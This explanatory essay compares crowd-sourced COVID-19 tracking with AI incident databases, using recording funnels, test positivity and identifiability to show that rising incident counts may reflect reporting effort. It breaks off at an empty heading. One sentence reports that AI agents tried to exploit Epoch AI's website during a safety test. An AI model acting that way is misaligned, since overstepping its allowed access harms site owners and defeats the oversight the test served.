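# Reporting Effort in Crowd-Sourced Disease Tracking and AI Incident Counts

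## Disease trackers, AI incident databases and the trend claims made from them

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist or a scammer using a cloned voice to extort money from a parent. Several public databases list such events, and journalists, researchers and policymakers cite the yearly totals when they argue about whether AI is doing more damage than it used to. These totals can change because the number of incidents changes or because people put more or less effort into recording them. Epidemiologists know this problem well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, volunteers and members of the public compiled infection counts that rose and fell with both the virus and the effort put into counting, and anyone who used those counts had to distinguish the two.

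The most prominent recent claim comes from the AI Index, a yearly report on the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, reports 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly count had stayed under 100 until 2022. The 2024 and 2025 totals come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), an open repository that human editors maintain, and later additions can still change them. The chapter also presents a second series from the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, whose AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) picks up several hundred incidents a month. The chapter concludes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase in reported AI incidents".

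In January, TIME magazine had carried a similar account, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, in which Booth (2026) reported that AIID incidents had grown by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents arising from people's interactions with chatbots rose, including delusions that users developed in conversation with ChatGPT. Reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022. Daniel Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, told TIME that closer media scrutiny of AI accounts for part of the rise. Neither he nor Booth estimated how large that part is, and nearly every conclusion one might draw from the 55% depends on it.

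Stanford HAI and Booth chose their words with some care. "Documented" and "reported" describe entries in a database, and readers make their own inference from those entries to harm in the world. The people behind the AIID have sometimes encouraged that inference. The database's founder wrote in an essay on its website that it had become "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". Atherton and McGregor (2026) are more modest in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, where they tell researchers that the collection is weakest when treated as a complete statistical census.

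### Three kinds of disease tracker

In disease tracking, "crowd-sourced" can describe at least three arrangements. They differ in who supplies the information and who enters it into the dataset.

State and territory health departments counted COVID tests, infections and deaths and published the totals. Volunteers for the COVID Tracking Project copied these totals by hand every day, double-checked them and published a national table. They did not deal with individual patients, and they had nothing to copy when a state published no figure. They began because they wanted complete testing figures, without which a case count is hard to interpret. According to the UCSF Library, which keeps the project's archive, the effort started at *The Atlantic* and drew in more than 800 volunteers and staff, who collected figures every day from 7 March 2020 to 7 March 2021. They covered the 50 states, five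 territories and the District of Columbia.

The Open COVID-19 Data Working Group, made up mainly of academic researchers and volunteers, collected data on individual patients. Early in 2020 it began building a line list, a table with one row per patient. Each row gave the patient's age, sex, location, date of first symptoms and travel history, as far as these were public. Volunteers entered the details from health authorities and news outlets, often a few patients at a time. The project later became Global.health, which automated much of the collection.

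In participatory surveillance, members of the public report their own symptoms and often those of others in their household. *Public health for the people* (Wójcik, Brownstein and colleagues, 2014) reviews such systems in 13 countries and traces the internet version back to the Great Influenza Survey, which a group in the Netherlands and Dutch-speaking Belgium started in the 2003/2004 flu season. People register, answer some background questions and then get a weekly email asking about symptoms. Software applies a fixed rule to the answers. In Flu Near You, an American system that Boston Children's Hospital and two partners launched in 2011, a participant with a fever and either a cough or a sore throat counts as a case of influenza-like illness. Outbreaks Near Me, which grew out of Flu Near You during the pandemic, works on the same principle and also asks about COVID-19.

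Healthy participants also answer the weekly email, so the organisers know how many people replied as well as how many were ill. They can publish the share of respondents who were ill, which they couldn't calculate from a list of cases alone.

### Who fills the AI databases

The AIID is closest to the line list. Its editors read public documents about an event, write one numbered record for it, called an incident ID, and attach the sources that describe it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Atherton et al., 2024) cites the CVE Program as the inspiration. That program gives each catalogued cybersecurity vulnerability a standard identifier so that everyone can refer to the same one. At the time of the paper, the AIID held just over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 source documents. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had passed 1,800.

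The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, with substantial support from the Digital Safety Research Institute. The database lists two incident editors, Atherton and Sean McGregor. Anyone may submit a source through a web form, but the leaderboard lists 902 new incidents under Atherton's name, against 156 from all anonymous contributors together and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former data editor. Some of Atherton's entries do not begin with an outside submission. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, attributed part of a batch of 148 new incident IDs to research into older coverage.

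In the AIID, a "report" is any source document that an editor attaches to an incident, and most of these documents are news articles. People often suppose that victims or the companies responsible file the reports. The term encourages this mistake because in American aviation, where operators must by law report accidents to a regulator, an "incident report" is what they send in. According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, no comparable duty existed for AI, so the editors built the collection from events notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled most of the first set by running Google searches and reading the promising links on the first three pages of results. Booth notes that the European Union and California have since passed laws that require developers to report some incidents, but those reports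 go to the authorities and concern only the most serious cases.

The AI Incident Database accepts first-hand material if it has been published. Atherton and McGregor rank court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures above news stories as the basis for a new record, and they will accept a social-media post from someone involved when no other direct evidence exists. Of the five newest sources on the database's home page in mid-November 2026, four were notices from organisations close to the event. Epoch AI, a research organisation, described how AI agents had tried to exploit its website during another firm's safety test. The Slovenian medical chamber warned about a doctored video of one of its surgeons, a Japanese city announced that its driverless bus had struck a stone wall, and a New York medical school told patients about unauthorised use of their data. The fifth was a news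 story about a romance scam in Taiwan. All five were public documents rather than private statements to the database, but five documents from one day are too few to show that news is no longer the main source.

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a separate site for confidential reporting by companies, according to the trade-press article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of Carnegie Mellon University slides for a government workshop, suggests a compulsory federal repository because it "would enable first-hand, validated reports". This suggests that existing databases lack a good supply of such reports.

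The AIM uses almost no crowdsourcing. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and a commercial news service, Event Registry, supplies the material. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then pick out the AI incidents and hazards and write the titles and summaries. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event in which AI could plausibly have led to harm but did not. The closest equivalent in disease tracking is HealthMap, which automatically scans the news for outbreaks and comes from the same Boston hospital as Flu Near You. By November 2026 the OECD site listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times the AIID's total. Much of that gap exists because the AIM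 covers news in many languages and does not depend on an editor having time for each event. The OECD has also been working on a public submission form, which would make the AIM a little more like the AIID.

A third collection is the AIAAIC Repository, whose name stands for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies". According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry, it began in June 2019 as a private professional project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource. Its founder, Charlie Pownall, and volunteer contributors write the entries from press coverage and other public documents, and outsiders can propose cases. The repository includes controversies as well as harmful events, and ordinary algorithms and automation as well as AI. This scope is broader than the AIID's, so their totals should not be expected to match.

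The MIT AI Incident Tracker labels records from the AIID and collects no incidents of its own. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how a language model labels each record, 1,600 of them so far, by cause, type of harm and severity. If the AIID's editors add fifty incidents for 2025, the tracker's count for 2025 grows by fifty at its next update. Booth's breakdown by category came from the tracker. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study that compared several models' labels with those of two human reviewers on ten incidents. After some changes to the instructions, the models agreed with the reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. This is modest evidence that the labels are sensible, but it doesn't measure how many incidents the AIID has missed.

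Our World in Data also publishes a chart of yearly AI incidents, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), which adapts AIID figures from the AI Index. The rising lines shown by Stanford, TIME, MIT and Our World in Data all come from the same count.

### Count, true number, rate and trend

Suppose the police in a small town record 40 stolen bicycles one year and 60 the next. These are reported counts. The true number also includes thefts that were never recorded. Suppose it was 100 in both years, but owners went to the police more often in the second year because insurers had started asking for a police reference number. The recording probability, which epidemiologists call ascertainment, is the chance that a theft ends up in the police figures. In this example, it rose from 40% to 60%.

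Suppose cycling also became fashionable, and the number of bicycles in the town doubled from 5,000 to 10,000. The number of bicycles is the exposure, or the amount of opportunity for harm. The harm rate is thefts per bicycle, which fell by half, from 20 per thousand to 10 per thousand. A trend is the change in one of these quantities over time. The reported count rose by half, the true number of thefts stayed the same, and each bicycle was less likely to be stolen.

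The quantities fit together in a single line:

reported count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

For the second year that gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 60. The AI Index figures can be broken down in the same way, but only the total count is known. A 55% rise in the count might reflect 55% more use of AI with nothing else changed, more harm per use, a larger share of harmful events reaching the database, or a mixture in which one factor even fell. Anyone who reads the rise as proof that AI systems became more dangerous is assuming that the amount of use and the share of harmful events reported stayed the same.

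A count that misses nine events in ten can still show a trend correctly, as long as it keeps missing about the same share. Wójcik and colleagues describe a comparison between the Great Influenza Survey and the official Dutch network of family doctors, in which the rate of flu-like illness among the survey's volunteers was ten times the rate recorded by the doctors throughout. Most people with flu never see a doctor, so the official figures missed most of them, but both series peaked in the same week.

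Rates for AI harm are scarce, but the AI Index chapter contains something close to one. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations in 2024 and again in 2025, and the share that reported any AI incident was 8% both times, although the AIID's count rose by 55% over the same two years. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China, relied on what companies chose to admit, and measured incidents per organisation, although an organisation may well have used far more AI in the second year, so its results can't show whether AI became more harmful.

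## How an event becomes a recorded case

The recording probability combines the chances of several separate steps. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, write it down and make the record public. A database that covers events of that kind then has to pick it up. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this route as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. McGregor, the AIID editor, co-wrote the paper.

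Epidemiologists use the same kind of funnel for infections and have put numbers on it. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* (Desta, Ota and colleagues, 2023) estimates what share of infections got past each step. It covers the period up to 23 May 2020, when tests still went mainly to people who met official criteria.

### The six filters

Events that could become recorded cases include a woman paying a ransom after a scammer imitates her son's voice with AI, and a Toronto resident catching COVID-19 in April 2020.

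The woman will probably discover the crime within hours, when her son answers his own phone. Other harms are harder to notice. An applicant rejected by a faulty credit-scoring model sees only an ordinary rejection letter. People notice an infection by its symptoms, and Desta and colleagues assumed that 83% of infected people had them. That figure came from reported cases and is probably too high, because people without symptoms seldom got tested. Estimates from other studies range from 23% to 80%.

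Attribution means recognising that AI was involved. If the woman thinks a human impersonator fooled her, the police have a fraud case but no one records an AI incident. For the Toronto resident, the equivalent step is suspecting COVID-19 and seeking a test. Of the people with symptoms, 43% met the testing criteria, 37% of those sought care, and an estimated 70% of those who sought care got a test. Willingness to seek care varies widely between countries. In the flu surveys that Wójcik and colleagues reviewed, 25% of ill participants saw a health professional in the Netherlands, 45% in Portugal and 76% in Belgium.

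Next, somebody has to create a record that survives, such as a police statement or a saved voicemail. For an infection, this record is the positive test result, and published studies suggest that the test picked up about 79% of infected people. The comparison between the two funnels is weakest here, because a positive test both confirms the infection and identifies the virus as its cause, while no laboratory can confirm that the voice on an unrecorded phone call was synthetic. The AIID works with allegations instead. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the AIID's guidance requires contributors to give only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

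The record must then reach someone who discloses it. COVID-19 was a notifiable disease, and about 80% of positive results reached Toronto's health department. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections* (Hall, Yohannes and colleagues, 2008) reports the judgement of Australian epidemiologists that laboratories passed on practically every positive result, because reporting was compulsory and computerised. A bank, by contrast, can keep its fraud files private. AI companies say little even about events that are already public. After the AIID began to collect official responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents had one, according to Richards and colleagues.

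If a local newspaper writes about the scam, someone still has to submit the article to the database. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit an article when they come across one, although some also run searches or set keyword alerts. The equivalent step in disease tracking is a volunteer entering a figure in the national table. The COVID Tracking Project's volunteers rarely missed a published figure because they had 56 jurisdictions to check and knew where each one published. The AIID's editors have no list of places where the next incident will appear.

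The last filter is scope, which corresponds to the case definition in disease tracking. Toronto had 9,014 reported cases outside care homes in the period, but Desta and colleagues analyzed only the 5,530 that had both symptoms and laboratory confirmation. For AI, the AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues looked, so counting both gives a total 58% higher than counting incidents alone.

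Events don't always reach the filters in this order. A victim who posts a screenshot creates a record and discloses it in one step, and a reporter may be the first person to suspect that AI was involved.

### How small changes multiply

The recording probability is the product of the six shares, provided that each share refers to the events that got past the filters before it. The Toronto figures give

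0.83 × 0.43 × 0.37 × 0.70 × 0.79 × 0.80 ≈ 0.058

Each of the six steps lost less than two-thirds of the cases that reached it, but only about 6% of cases got through all six. Desta and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with slightly different shares and got an average of 18 infections for each reported case, with most results between 12 and 29.

The 70% in the middle of that chain is partly a guess. In the team's online survey, only 17% to 23% of people who sought care said they had been tested. The researchers thought this was implausibly low for a pandemic and used it as a minimum. They took their most likely value, 75%, from *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, which applied a similar chain to swine flu. If they had used 20% instead of 70%, they would have estimated about 60 infections per reported case. A survey of antibodies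 in blood samples gave 11, with a range from 2 to 47, which is consistent with their estimate but also with many others.

Their results also suggest that the probability of recording an infection can change quickly. They estimated 28 infections per reported case up to 12 March and 14 from 10 April to 23 May, a change that would have doubled reported cases even if the number of infections had stayed level. Most of the improvement came from wider testing criteria, which 33% of people with symptoms met in the early period and 57% in the later one. The share of positive results that reached the health department also rose, from 65% to 80%. Estimates from the antibody survey moved in the opposite direction, from about 5 infections per reported case in March and April to 23 in May, but their margins of error are too wide to refute the model. Even with laboratories, compulsory reporting and a survey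 of the public, researchers could not be sure whether the recording probability had risen or fallen.

Nobody has measured the corresponding shares for AI incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues attach no percentages to their filters. Suppose that half of the events reaching each of the six filters get past it. One event in 64 then ends up in the database. If each share rises by a tenth, from 50% to 55%, one event in 36 does, and the count grows by 77% (1.1^6 ≈ 1.77). To produce the 55% rise in the AI Index, each share would have to rise by only 7.6%. Someone following only one of these steps would probably not notice a change that small.

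The recording probability cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow by 55% only if it starts below about 64%. In a system that already records nearly every event, a 55% jump in recorded cases would have to come mostly from an increase in the events themselves, but the AIID records far less than that share.

### One total, three unknowns

The identity from the bicycle example holds for each year separately. Dividing the second year by the first gives its growth form:

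count₂ / count₁ = (exposure₂ / exposure₁) × (harm rate₂ / harm rate₁) × (recording probability₂ / recording probability₁)

For the AIID's totals of 233 and 362, the left-hand side is 1.55. Each row below is a different account of what happened between 2024 and 2025, and its three ratios multiply to 1.55, apart from rounding.

| Use of AI | Harm per use | Recording probability |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | × 1.55 |
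| × 1.55 | unchanged | unchanged |
| × 2 | unchanged | × 0.78 |
| unchanged | × 2 | × 0.78 |
| × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.04 |

In the first row, the amount of harm did not change, but the database recorded a 55% larger share of it. In the third and fourth rows, the true number of harmful events doubled while the recording probability fell by 22%, so the published rise understates the true increase. In the last row, each use of AI became half as dangerous. The two totals are equally consistent with all five explanations.

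The rise in the count is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is an open question. If events enter the database independently of one another, random variation alone would leave the underlying ratio between about 1.3 and 1.8. The real margin is wider because editors sometimes add incidents in batches, but not wide enough to make chance a likely explanation.

Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that different values of the unknowns predict the same data. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) sets out the simplest version. The true number of events follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with average λ, and each event has a probability *p* of being reported. The reported count then follows a Poisson distribution with average λ*p*. An average of 1,000 events with a 20% chance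 of being reported and an average of 400 with a 50% chance both give an average of 200 reports, so more years of data can't distinguish them. Neutral assumptions don't solve the problem, because under some standard choices meant to express ignorance about both λ and *p*, the expected true number of events is infinite.

For a common family of epidemic models, Bracher and Held (2020) conclude in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* that the reporting probability generally has to come from outside the series of case counts. The week-to-week pattern could hold a clue, because each case leads to others, but models with different reporting probabilities can produce series with the same average, variance and correlation between weeks. The series are not identical in every respect, but in simulations the models fitted the data practically equally well.

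Adding explanatory variables doesn't solve the problem either. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) points out that a statistical model alone is not enough to determine whether a variable affects the events or the reporting of them. If recorded AI incidents rise with the number of chatbot users, the extra users may be suffering more harm, or more people may be recognising chatbot mistakes and complaining about them. To distinguish between these explanations, an analyst needs outside evidence, such as a set of cases known to be complete.

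Mengesha and colleagues treat the database counts as a lower limit on harm, which is reasonable if the entries are genuine. But minimums for two years don't limit the ratio between the true totals. If at least 233 harmful events happened in 2024 and at least 362 in 2025, the true number may still have fallen.

The identity also assumes that each entry stands for one event. The AIM groups news articles within a four-day window, so a later article about an old event can create a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

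### When a stable bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues warn against reading raw counts as harm, but they consider trends more robust than totals. They argue that stable biases "cancel out when compared across time periods" if the method of measurement stays fixed. The Dutch flu figures discussed earlier are an example. In the growth formula, a recording probability that stays the same has a ratio of 1, so it drops out. If the AIID recorded 2% of harmful events in both years, the true number of harmful events grew by 55%, the same as the count.

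Stanford HAI acknowledges that the AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. If that lean never changed, it would not distort the growth figure, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to dismiss the counts. Stanford HAI says it relies on the AIID for its "reliability and stable incident records". But entries can stay unchanged once editors have made them while the share of events that editors record changes from year to year, and the growth figure depends on that share.

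COVID-19 researchers relied on the same cancellation when they estimated the effective reproductive number, the average number of people one infected person infects. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, noted that most methods assumed that a constant fraction of cases was detected and reported. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, added that the observed cases must also be representative of a defined population. If testing moves from a heavily infected group to a less infected one, researchers may mistake the change in case numbers for a change in transmission. Gostic and colleagues recommended surveillance with a fixed testing protocol and warned that no statistical method can correct an estimate for unmeasured changes in sampling.

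Underreporting can bias an estimate even when the share of cases reported is constant. In the models that Bracher and Held studied, ignoring underreporting made the estimated reproductive number too low, because random gaps in the record weaken the correlation between one week's cases and the next. A ratio of yearly totals doesn't use that correlation, so it avoids this bias.

A ratio of recorded counts from two years is free of recording bias only if the average recording probability across all events is the same in both years. This holds if each kind of event keeps the same recording probability and the mix of kinds stays the same, even if the recorded events aren't representative. If that probability is also the same for every kind, the mix can change without introducing bias. Otherwise, the bias cancels only if changes happen to offset each other.

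A fixed protocol at the database is not enough to meet this condition. The AIID's editors can hold capture and scope steady by keeping their searches and definition constant, but they can't control whether victims notice harm, recognise AI, keep evidence or talk to a reporter. If journalists get better at recognising cloned voices, more scams will get past attribution even if the editors change nothing.

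A change in the mix of mild and severe cases can change the recorded count even when every filter stays the same. In the Australian study, Hall and colleagues found that the chance of a report depended heavily on how ill the patient was. Someone with salmonella who had bloody diarrhoea for at least five days had a 67% chance of seeing a doctor, an 85% chance that the doctor would order a test and a 98% chance that the laboratory would find the bacterium, so more than half of such cases reached the national statistics. Someone with a day or two of diarrhoea without blood had a 10% chance of seeing a doctor and a 7% chance that the doctor would order a test, and fewer than one in a hundred of these cases reached the statistics. A year with more severe cases and fewer mild ones would therefore appear to have more salmonella, even if the total number of cases was the same.

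The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 harmful events happen every year. The database records half of the conspicuous ones, such as fatal robotaxi crashes, but only one in a hundred of the less noticeable ones, such as unfair credit scores. This gap in recording rates is narrower than the one between severe and mild salmonella.

| Kind of event | Events, year 1 | Recorded, year 1 | Events, year 2 | Recorded, year 2 |
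|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 272 | 136 | 534 | 267 |
| Quiet | 9,728 | 97 | 9,466 | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 233 | 10,000 | 362 |

The count rises from 233 to 362, although the true number of events and the recording probability for each kind stay the same. A shift of 262 events in 10,000 from quiet to conspicuous accounts for the whole increase. Conspicuous harm nearly doubles, so someone who cared only about that would be right to worry. Anyone who took the count as a measure of all AI harm would wrongly conclude that it had risen 55%.

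If the mix of events and the probability of recording each kind had both stayed the same, each category's share of the AIID's entries would have stayed roughly the same too. But Booth's breakdown for TIME shows that some categories shrank in 2025 while others grew. Either the mix changed or some kinds of event became easier to record relative to others, so the argument from stable bias doesn't support the 55%. Comparing one narrow kind of event over time, such as robotaxi collisions, mostly avoids the problem of a changing mix, but the probability of recording that kind may still have changed.

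## Search effort: virus testing and editors' research

An infection or AI incident is more likely to be recorded when people search harder for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, that mostly meant running more tests. At the AIID, it means that editors read more news, in more languages, and make time to write up the incidents they find.

### Tests and cases

Suppose 10,000 people in a city have the virus in each of two weeks. Laboratories test 5,000 people in the first week and get 1,000 positive results. In the second week they test a similar group of 10,000 people and get 2,000. The reported count has doubled, but the number of infections hasn't changed. MPR News' *Behind the numbers* (2020) told Minnesota readers that rising case numbers could mean that the disease was spreading or that testing was finding a larger share of the people who had it.

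Test positivity is the share of tests that come back positive. In the example it is 20% in both weeks, which suggests that the extra cases came from the extra tests. Calculating it requires a count of all tests, including negative ones, and the United States had no reliable national count in early 2020. Two members of the COVID Tracking Project explain why in The Atlantic's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had never collected comprehensive national testing data for any infectious disease. It began building an electronic system in April 2020 and took just over a year to connect every state. In the meantime, the project's volunteers compiled test totals, because without those totals nobody could tell whether a low case count meant few infections or few tests.

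Columbia Journalism Review describes the original spreadsheet, by the journalists Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, as a snapshot full of officials' quotes and estimates of testing capacity. It would not have been much use for showing a trend, which requires counts from several days in a row. Jeff Hammerbacher, who came from data science, had been collecting those.

Positivity only partly corrects for testing, because the mix of people tested changes with the number of tests. When tests are scarce, doctors save them for the patients most likely to have the virus. When supplies improve, the extra tests go to people with milder symptoms or none. Suppose only 8% of the 5,000 additional people in the example have the virus.

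| | People tested | Positive results | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Week 2, same kind of people | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Week 2, extra tests go to milder cases | 10,000 | 1,400 | 14% |

In the last row, cases have risen by 40% and positivity has fallen by 30%, although there are still 10,000 infections. Someone who followed only cases would think the epidemic was growing, while someone who followed only positivity would think it was shrinking.

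Case counts and positivity are more useful together. Wider testing alone should raise case counts and lower positivity, so if both rise, infections have probably risen too. This matters because people sometimes use testing to explain away a real increase. In July 2020 President Trump told a White House briefing, "When you test, you create cases." A statistician replied in The Conversation's *Test positivity rate* that it was untrue that testing alone had caused the rise in American cases.

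Some states calculated positivity as a share of tests and others as a share of people tested, and many people took several tests. Public Health Madison & Dane County's *Understanding Percent Positivity* reports 366,896 tests of 202,984 people in one Wisconsin county by the end of September. If 5% of those people had tested positive once, positivity would have been 5% of people or 2.8% of tests. According to The Atlantic's article, states that counted people appeared to do much less testing than the rest, but officials still based travel rules and reopening decisions on state positivity. By the time the project stopped collecting data, all but two jurisdictions counted tests.

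### Testing expands in 2020 and disappears from view in 2022

Early in the pandemic, almost any expansion of testing found infections that were already there. The London epidemiologist Adam Kucharski and his colleagues estimated that about ten people had COVID-19 symptoms for every case officials had confirmed in Wuhan in January 2020, according to Scientific American's *Massive Google-Funded COVID Database Will Track Variants and Immunity*. Desta and colleagues estimated that officials in Toronto found a larger share of infections that spring mainly because they let more people get tested.

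PBS NewsHour's *Data is key to fighting the coronavirus* reported that, by early summer, the COVID Tracking Project had counted 29 million Americans tested and 2.4 million diagnosed. That is a positivity of about 8%, although the 29 million probably mixes people with tests, given how states counted. In August, TIME noted that daily new cases had fallen by about 13,100 within two weeks, which seemed to result from the restrictions that many states had brought back. But over roughly the same time, daily tests had dropped from about 820,000 to 710,000, at practically the same rate as cases. Some of the improvement may have been real, but how much could not be determined from the case count.

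Deaths offered a partial check, since a fatal infection is harder to overlook than a mild one. In ProPublica's *How to Understand COVID-19 Numbers*, the epidemiologist Maimuna Majumder recommended tracking deaths, although they typically came three weeks to a month after new cases.

In 2022 people tested themselves for COVID-19 more than ever, but the official case count became less accurate. The Omicron variant had caused a shortage of laboratory tests, and the federal government sent out rapid home tests. Among Americans with COVID-like symptoms, the share using a home test rose from about 5.7% in autumn 2021 to 20.1% the following winter, according to a national study cited in *Comparison of COVID-19 home-testers vs. laboratory-testers in New York State*. People usually did not report positive home results to health authorities. *The Importance of Incorporating At-Home Testing Into SARS-CoV-2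 Point Prevalence Estimates* found no systematic way of counting these results in American states or localities, whereas Australia and the United Kingdom had set up ways for people to report their own.

*Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* measured the effect by comparing official cases with infections that people reported in 17 rounds of a national survey, with 408,515 responses. Up to January 2022 the two series had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Over the following year the correlation was 0.55, weak enough that chance could explain it. *The prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infection and other public health outcomes* describes a survey of 1,030 adults in New York City, which implied about 1.5 million adult infections in two weeks of spring 2022, compared with 51,218 official cases. That is 29 infections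 per case, roughly twice the Toronto estimate for April and May 2020, when laboratory tests were scarce, although the two estimates used different methods.

Using positivity didn't fix the problems with the official figures. In the week ending 8 January 2022, positivity was 17.3% for home tests and 29.1% for laboratory tests, according to another study cited in the New York State comparison. Differences in accuracy may account for some of the gap, but different people also used the two kinds of test. When a health department calculated positivity from laboratory tests alone, the group it measured changed as people switched to home tests.

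An AI company's complaint form could lower the AIID's incident count, much as home tests lowered case counts. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, but are reluctant to document harm because plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain the records. If more people complained to the company instead of to a journalist, recorded incidents could fall even if the products had not improved.

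### When cases outran the volunteers

Someone must also enter the cases that testing finds. In January 2020, Moritz Kraemer, an epidemiologist at Oxford, shared a Google spreadsheet of individual patients, and dozens of colleagues began adding to it. The spreadsheet became the Open COVID-19 Data Working Group's line list. Patients' details were scattered over hundreds of websites in dozens of formats and several languages, according to Google's *The important role of anonymized data in fighting disease* (2021). By 5 February the list held 18,529 records.

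In *Epidemiological data from the COVID-19 outbreak, real-time case information*, Xu, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020) noticed that detailed information about patients had already become harder to find after 23 January. They predicted that if the epidemic kept growing, health agencies would stop describing individual cases and publish only totals, as they had during the 2009 flu pandemic. The group wrote that it might then have to record totals too.

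The spreadsheet became overloaded at about 100,000 cases. Engineers from Google and its charitable arm came to help in April and wrote software to import data automatically from about 60 governments. Oxford Martin School's *Research consortium including Oxford University and Google.org announce new platform* (2021) reports that the help consisted of ten full-time fellows and seven part-time volunteers. The resulting platform, Global.health, launched in February 2021 with 24 million cases, but only half of them had data on a dozen variables. Kucharski welcomed the money. "If you just rely on volunteers, it's often not sustainable," he said in the article, which Scientific American republished. Curation has since ended, and Global.health lists the COVID-19 dataset as inactive, with coverage up to December 2023.

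The working group did not publish its hours, but a CDC team that built a similar list by hand did. In *Lessons Learned from CDC's Global COVID-19 Early Warning and Response Surveillance System*, Ricks, Njie and colleagues (2022) report how long the staff worked each week, how many new cases they recorded outside mainland China and the United States, and how many of those cases had any information about the patient's exposure, such as travel or contact with a known case.

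| Week ending (2020) | Hours worked | New cases | Cases with exposure information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 70 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 February | 184 | 135 | 129 |
| 8 February | 294 | 186 | 161 |
| 15 February | 235 | 331 | 163 |
| 22 February | 296 | 1,037 | 389 |
| 29 February | 302 | 5,238 | 274 |
| 7 March | 345 | 17,346 | 336 |

In the last two weeks of the table, new cases grew almost 17-fold and the team's hours grew by 17%, but the number of cases with exposure information fell slightly. An epidemiologist who plotted only those cases would have concluded that the outbreak had peaked in February. Ricks and colleagues attribute the missing detail to countries providing less of it, so tired staff were not necessarily the cause. Seven people could hardly have investigated 17,000 cases a week anyway.

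Suppose volunteers can enter at most 1,000 cases a week, and the weekly number of cases goes from 500 to 1,000, 2,000 and then 4,000. The volunteers record 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000. The recorded curve levels off while cases keep doubling, because the recording probability falls from 100% to 25%. If cases then drop to 2,000, the volunteers still record 1,000, so the curve doesn't show the decline either.

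Reporting by professionals also became less complete. During the 2022 mpox outbreak in England, local health teams used long questionnaires to find out when patients' symptoms had started, and these became optional as cases grew. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* reports that the share of cases with an onset date fell from over 90% before June to around 50% by mid-July, which distorted the epidemic curve by date of symptoms. In Portugal, the law required doctors and public health staff to file separate reports on each laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 case. *COVID-19 surveillance* found that the monthly share of cases with neither report rose and fell with the number of cases until January 2021. After that the link disappeared, and by July 2021 the share was 69%. A heavy workload may have started the decline in reporting, but it can't fully explain it.

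But a small team can still keep a complete list when case numbers are large. A Canadian group of just over a dozen volunteers built a line list of 519,292 cases by 21 December 2020, exactly the official count. *A sub-national real-time epidemiological and vaccination database for the COVID-19 pandemic* (Berry, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) describes their method. Each day, the leaders looked up how many new cases each region had announced and put that number on a task list. A volunteer claimed the task and created one row for each case, entering "Not Reported" wherever details were unavailable. Because the official total fixed the number of rows, a shortage of time or information reduced the detail in the list but not the number of cases. The CDC list benefited in the same way. By 7 March it had 24,311 cases, compared with 24,767 in the Johns Hopkins University tracker.

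### Who finds incidents for the AIID

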